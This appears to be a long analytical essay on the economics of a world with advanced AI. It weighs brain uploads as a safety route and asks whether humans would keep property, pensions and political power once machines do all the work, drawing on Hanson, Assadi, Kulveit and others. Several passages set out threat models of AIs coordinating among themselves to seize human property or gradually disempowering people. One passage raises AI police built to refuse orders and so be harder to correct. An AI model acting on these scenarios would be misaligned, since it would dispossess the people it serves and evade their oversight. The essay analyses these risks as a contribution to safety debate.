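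Uploads will probably come too late, after people have already built the AI that uploads were supposed to make safe. Supervising that AI with uploads would also be slower and more expensive than using living people, who can use AI tools to help them.

An upload might not be trustworthy either. Alcohol, lack of sleep and small chemical differences can change a person's memory and judgement, so slight errors in simulating how the brain learns might leave an upload permanently confused or gradually turn it into someone else. Power could corrupt even a perfect copy of a decent person, and making the copy far more intelligent would change it unpredictably. Researchers can already learn about human values by questioning and observing living people, without destroying their brains.

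One reply is that brain emulation is easier to test than AI alignment. Researchers can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, down to the firing of its neurons, but they have no safe superintelligence to compare a new AI with. This is a real advantage, although it is much harder to test how a person would behave after years as an upload.

Another reply is that governments might stop AGI for long enough to let uploads catch up. Someone who expects this might want to fund emulation now. Suppose a ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, uploads would take *T* months to build, and early funding saves *d* of those months. The funding makes the difference only if the ban would have collapsed during the months saved, and the chance of that is

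e^(−*h*(*T* − *d*)) − e^(−*hT*)

Early funding for emulation makes little difference if the ban is very stable, because uploads would arrive in time without it, or if the ban is very fragile, because they would arrive too late even with it. If the ban still allows AI good enough to help build uploads in 12 months, and early funding saves one of those months, the funding has at most about a 3 per cent chance of deciding whether uploads arrive in time, whatever the value of *h*. If the ban also rules out such AI, uploads might take 22 years, and funding that saves five of them has at most a 9 per cent chance of doing so. Multiplying by the chance that governments agree on a ban in the first place makes both figures much smaller, so the hope of getting uploads before AI is a weak reason to fund emulation for anyone who doesn't expect a long ban.

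### Whether emulation research could do harm

Some critics think that brain emulation research would make AI more dangerous. To make an upload with a particular person's values, researchers would have to copy nearly everything about the brain accurately, including whatever produces affection and guilt. An AI developer would need only the parts that make brains good at learning. Researchers would probably understand some of those parts long before they could build a complete upload, and developers could then use them in an AI with very different goals. An emulation project that ran out of money halfway might therefore lead to more powerful AI without producing any uploads.

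Researchers who lack data might also train a network to fill the gaps. In the worm and fly experiment, such a network learned to walk, but the model became no more like either animal. Training could similarly make an incomplete human emulation more capable without making it more like a human.

Defenders of the research reply that AI has advanced very quickly with little help from neuroscience, so a leak from an emulation project would add little. They add that a wiring map is a snapshot that does not by itself show how a brain learns. But they think it could help scientists find the small groups of cells behind drives such as compassion, which might be useful for designing an AI's motives. Critics answer that a published map would still make it easier to build part of a brain, and that somebody could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it for other purposes.

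The reply that AI is advancing anyway is convincing only as long as nobody has stopped it. Under a ban, a secret project might be able to build AGI with the help of a learning method copied from the brain. Yet uploads would also be most useful under a ban. A government that banned AGI and hoped for uploads instead would therefore have to watch brain research almost as closely as AI research.

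## Whether people without economic power can keep property and payments

Whether uploads or AGI come first, most biological humans could produce nothing anyone needs to buy. People who plan to live on investments and people who expect public payments would then both depend on others continuing to honour their claims. A share is a claim on a company's profits, and a basic income is a claim on a government's revenue. Both are worth something only while whoever controls the machines, the courts and the police keeps paying.

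### Why the strong might leave others' property alone

In his 1994 essay, Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital. He replied that our children could likewise refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American state pension. He added that most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members acted together, but they rarely try. In his example, short people know that if they kill the tall tonight, "all the blond people might go next week", which would include some of the short.

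The rules that protect weak people's property also protect strong people from one another, so breaking them is risky for everybody. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live among humans, under the same laws. He thought that especially heavy taxes on uploads, or laws that made them property, might be particularly unwise, because slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. In a footnote he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

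In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compared people in a world of superior robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner moving abroad needs low prices, some people she likes, and a government that keeps thieves in check, but she doesn't need the locals to share her values or want her skills. Hanson thought humans should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a law with them. If robots also used that law to keep the peace among themselves, they could not easily abandon it.

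In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a newer version of the argument. He treats property as a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. He argues that AIs will need some way to avoid fighting over resources, and a property system is already in place. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer summarises the idea as a bet that something so useful throughout human history would also be useful to very intelligent AIs. *AI rights for human safety* adds that if AIs could own things and make contracts, they and humans could make many small trades, and each side would have more to lose from violence, though it says such rights would not solve every problem.

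A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the people's share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the seizure sets a precedent, and each AI now has a chance *q* of being the next victim and losing everything. Leaving aside the cost of the fight, seizure pays on average only if

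(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1, or equivalently *q* < *h*

If people own 30 per cent of everything, the AIs gain by robbing them unless the AIs' own chance of being robbed next, *q*, is at least 30 per cent. A one-in-a-million chance is enough to protect people who own only a millionth. People would therefore be in the most danger early on, while they were still rich, and would become safer as their share of the economy shrank. But if the AIs were sure that they would not be next, *q* would be zero and no share would be small enough to protect people.

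### Pensioners and tall people

Workers keep supporting pensioners partly because they expect to be old themselves. Many also love their parents, and would have to look after them if the pension stopped. Pensioners vote, too, and young people have no easy way to organise a revolt against them. An AI, however, will never become a retired human, and it will care about people only if its makers succeed in giving it that value. A million copies of one AI could probably also organise much more easily than a million young people.

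The comparison with tall people has a different weakness because height has no natural cutoff. A mob that set out to kill the tall would have to argue about where to stop, and most families include people on both sides of any line. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that the difference between humans and robots gives robots a clear line to organise around. A robot that helped rob humans would have little reason to fear that a subgroup of robots, such as those with blue paint, would be next.

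Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another online supplement to their book. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he is a thief and refuses to do business with him. AIs could likewise consistently respect one another's property while ignoring ours, especially if they could make agreements among themselves in ways that people couldn't. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a different rule, such as one that grants property rights only to a single superintelligence, only to beings with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or only to AIs.

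Hanson's argument works better for uploads, which were its original subject. An upload would remember being human and might have a daughter who was still human. Someone with half her brain replaced by electronics would be hard to classify as human or machine. But if most uploads were copies of the same 1,000 people, few biological humans would have a relative among them, and the ties between the two groups would be weaker.

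Even among humans, the fear of losing one's own property next has often failed to protect a rich minority. In 1972 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave and handed their businesses to his supporters. Asians were about 1 per cent of the population and ran much of its trade. Hanson could reply that they lived largely apart from other Ugandans, so the case fits his warning about segregation. The seizure also badly damaged Uganda's economy, because the new owners often couldn't run the shops and factories. Machines would not have that problem if they took property from people who did no work.

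### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose their claims to property and payments without any revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not work without people. If AI takes over the work, the systems will no longer depend on people, and voting, protest and consumer choice will have less influence.

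Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People earn money by producing things, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI will take business from those that don't. Employers and students will stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, so people will be less skilled even before machines can do the work. Managers will also leave more decisions about suppliers and investments to AI, because having a human check each one slows the company down. Eventually most spending may come from AI-run businesses buying from one another. People could still be rich, but they might struggle to get necessities if these businesses outbid them for land and energy, or if companies stopped maintaining the supply chains for human goods.

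Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need helped persuade rulers to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, and uses AI for surveillance, policing and war, depends much less on people's cooperation. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

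Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This protection has always been imperfect, and AI could weaken it further by writing, recommending and even consuming most of what circulates. An idea that harmed people could then keep spreading among machines. Culture also affects payments, because a government is more likely to keep supporting people who don't work if its voters and officials believe those people deserve it.

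The economy, the state and public opinion all influence one another, so a healthy state may fail to restrain a harmful economy, and public opinion may fail to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for decades used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it solves the problem of lost wages but makes people's security depend more heavily on the state. Meanwhile, the state is losing its reasons to look after them, including its dependence on their taxes.

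Each company, official and voter could get what they asked for from their AI and still be part of a system that nobody would have chosen.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They also act on what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the greatest disruption may come from people anticipating advanced AI, before it arrives.

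Public hostility to AI and the campaigns for a ban on superintelligence support Jedlička's criticism. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it. Timing matters a great deal, because a general strike is a powerful threat, but only while people run the power stations. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think that late resistance would succeed.

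### States that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the future with countries whose governments depend on oil or minerals for revenue. Most governments gain from having educated, productive citizens to tax. A ruler who gets his money from an oil field needs only enough people to get the oil to a port, so he gets little return from schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same incentives. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of it in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

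A comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog shows that oil money has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 a year | Just over $8,000 a year |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
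| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a believable threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would help people under full automation, because AI could detect a conspiracy early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. If they are right, the oil states may even be too hopeful a guide to the future, because a ruler like the president of Equatorial Guinea still needs human guards, who have families.

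The comparison is more encouraging for countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The United States and Europe would already have elections, courts and a free press when full automation arrived. But oil did not replace the voters, journalists and civil servants who made those institutions work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring unprecedented freedom.

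### Inequality without limit

Even if the law protected everyone's property, a few people might eventually own nearly everything. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and get better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can replace all labour.

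They explain the difference with hammers. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. When rich people accumulated capital in the past, the return on each extra machine fell and the workers who used the machines became more valuable, so wages rose and accumulation increased inequality less than it otherwise would have. Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Robots remain useful however many there are, and almost all income goes to the robots' owners.

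Small differences in saving and returns can then grow for ever. Suppose one family earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, while another earns 15 per cent and reinvests seven tenths. Their wealth grows by 18 and 10.5 per cent a year. After 50 years, the gap between them has widened by a factor of

(1.18 / 1.105)^50 ≈ 27

The second family is also nearly 150 times richer than it was, so it has fallen behind the first without becoming poor. People with nothing to invest don't share in these gains. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Housing is about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and it contributes nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and small savers can't invest in them.

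Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or something equivalent, could prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because investors could quickly shift to countries with lower taxes. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. The country with the lower tax would then have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. It might then grow so fast that other countries could no longer pressure it.

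### Who would pay a tax on capital

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. For labour's share of income to reach zero, he argues, machines must either replace people perfectly in every task or accumulate without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress raises the return they need, because it quickly makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return after that loss, each new machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. People would then still have some bargaining power as workers.

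This is a reason to doubt that the endpoint is inevitable, but it is not decisive. Hardware becomes obsolete because the next generation is better or cheaper, which also gives investors a reason to buy the new hardware.

Albrecht's argument about the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, and a government taxes the return at 50 per cent. Investors will now build only machines that earn 8 per cent. There will be fewer machines, each worker will have less equipment, and wages will fall. In his model, this hurts workers in the long run even if they receive all the revenue. With *K* machines producing output *f*(*K*), wages and payments together come to

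workers' income = *f*(*K*) − (δ + ρ)*K*

where δ is the rate at which machines lose value and ρ is the return that savers insist on. This is largest when one more machine adds exactly δ + ρ to output, and that is where investors stop if there is no tax.

The result depends on workers having wages to lose. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, people without capital would get nothing except through charity or a tax on capital owners. They accept that the tax would slow growth but think it would be worthwhile. Albrecht's warning therefore applies mainly to the years before full automation, when a badly timed tax could reduce the wages people still earned.

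### The missing premise

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this debate takes the most important things for granted, namely that humans will survive, remain the main owners of capital, control governments that can collect taxes, and have their property respected forever, even when the property is a galaxy. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares a human legal title to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea.

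Mowshowitz also sees a problem with giving AIs property rights, as Assadi recommends. AIs will struggle to do business if they can't own anything, but if they can, the best investors will be AIs, and they will gradually acquire nearly everything without stealing it. If humans lost their wealth too slowly, the AIs might decide to take the rest. He is much less worried about inequality itself. He thinks that if people did keep control, a very small tax could make everyone rich, and he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned a galaxy. A reader replied that extreme inequality endangers property because people with no stake in the rules stop defending them.

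Trammell and Patel suggest that democracy might survive even when nobody needs people for production, because people could keep political power through their ability to cause destruction. They also suggest that societies could find safer ways to spread power deliberately, much as people go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit answered that biological weapons threaten humans far more than a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to reduce a large population that could hold it to ransom. He seems right about violence, but his reply leaves open whether people could find another source of power.

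### Funds and pensions

Norway is the best example of a country that shares a windfall. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, roughly $9,000 per person, on public services instead of payments to individuals. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy this, because Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil.

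Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests entirely abroad, so Norwegians own small parts of thousands of companies they don't work for, in countries whose governments they don't elect. In that respect they resemble humans with shares in a machine economy. Other countries honour Norway's claims partly because they also own assets abroad and want the same treatment. But governments don't honour every foreign claim, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

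Alaska's government cut a yearly payment to residents when it needed the money. The state constitution has protected the capital of Alaska's oil fund since 1976, but only an ordinary law set the formula for the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court ruled the following year that the veto was legal. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, yet the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. The fund survived, but voters couldn't protect the dividend even though nearly all of them received it.

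Pensions have a better record, although they are less secure in law than many people think. The United States has paid Social Security every month since 1940. But when the government deported Ephram Nestor for having been a Communist, he lost his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court held that his 19 years of contributions gave him no property right to it. Greece cut its pensions repeatedly after 2010 as a condition of its rescue loans. Pensioners are usually safe because politicians fear losing their votes, which would protect people under full automation only if elections still decided who controlled the machines.

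### Aristocrats and indigenous peoples

British landowners are a closer parallel to people who hope to live on capital while the economy changes. Farming produced about a third of the country's output in 1800 and less than a tenth by 1900. Most aristocrats kept their land, and those who owned coal or urban land did very well, but as a group they lost their leading position to industrialists. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets after rejecting one that taxed land. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent after the Second World War.

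*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) draws on this history to argue that new kinds of capital appear in periods of rapid change, and those who understand them buy early. In the next transition, AIs are likely to have the better information. The aristocrats' children could also marry into industrial families or take jobs in banks, an escape that most humans would lack. And the aristocrats were lucky to live in the country they did, since Russian landowners lost everything within months of the 1917 revolution.

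The dispossession of indigenous peoples is the most worrying case, because the stronger side saw the weaker one as a separate group. American settlers generally respected one another's land titles while they took land from Native Americans. Taking that land didn't make their own titles less secure, so *q* in the earlier calculation was close to zero.

The Dawes Act of 1887 raises a problem for Hanson's remedy of shared property law. The act was supposed to integrate Native Americans by dividing tribal land into private plots. The government sold much of the land left over to settlers, and many families then lost their plots through debt, taxes or sales they didn't understand. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. Sharing the stronger party's property law made it easier for them to lose their land, because they had to use that law against people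 who knew it much better. Humans dealing with AI lawyers could be in a similar position.

A claim to property can also survive long after the property is taken. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Lakota more than $100 million for the Black Hills, which the government had taken a century earlier. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land. The award was possible because they had survived and American attitudes had changed. Nobody knows whether an AI's attitudes would change in the same way. However, developers have at least some chance to shape an AI's values in advance, which nobody could do with the settlers.

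### What could make claims safer

The main proposals would each remove one weakness and leave others.

| Safeguard | What it would add | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held ownership | Many people with income of their own and a reason to defend property | Courts that uphold their titles, and machines that obey their owners |
| A constitutional guarantee | Payments that a government can't easily cut | Judges, and someone to enforce their rulings |
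| AI loyal to citizens | A defender as fast and well informed as the other side | Reliable alignment, and control over who can change the AI |

In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine propose that ordinary people should have AI of their own, trained on data they control and able to run on cheap computers, so that nobody has to hope for a basic income that may never come. It would be harder to take property unnoticed from millions of owners than from a few. But a family's computer would have to compete with huge data centres, and Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning more than small ones. Shares in the data centres might be better to own, provided people couldn't sell them in a bad year.

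Alaska's experience suggests that a constitution should protect the payment as well as the fund, and should set the payment as a share of output. Even then, a court relies on others to enforce its rulings. In 1832 the Supreme Court found that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the decision, and six years later federal troops drove the Cherokee out. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, a constitutional right would protect people only if the machines would enforce it against the government.

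That makes the loyalty of AI the most important of these safeguards and the hardest to achieve. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests and keep up with opposing AI systems. Governments could also build military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, as a human soldier can. But such AI would be harder to correct if its judgement were wrong, and if it were built to accept every correction, it would serve whoever gained control of it.

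In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that each generation could pay the next to keep particular commitments, as people have done for centuries. He considers this easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will have good values. But humans would need enough wealth to keep paying and a court that would hold the AIs to the contract, so the arrangement depends on the same respect for human claims that it is meant to secure.

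All of these safeguards would be easier to introduce while governments still needed their citizens. Yet Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that limits AI to keep people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Even a guarantee that worked at home would do little to protect people from a foreign government or AI that had never agreed to it.
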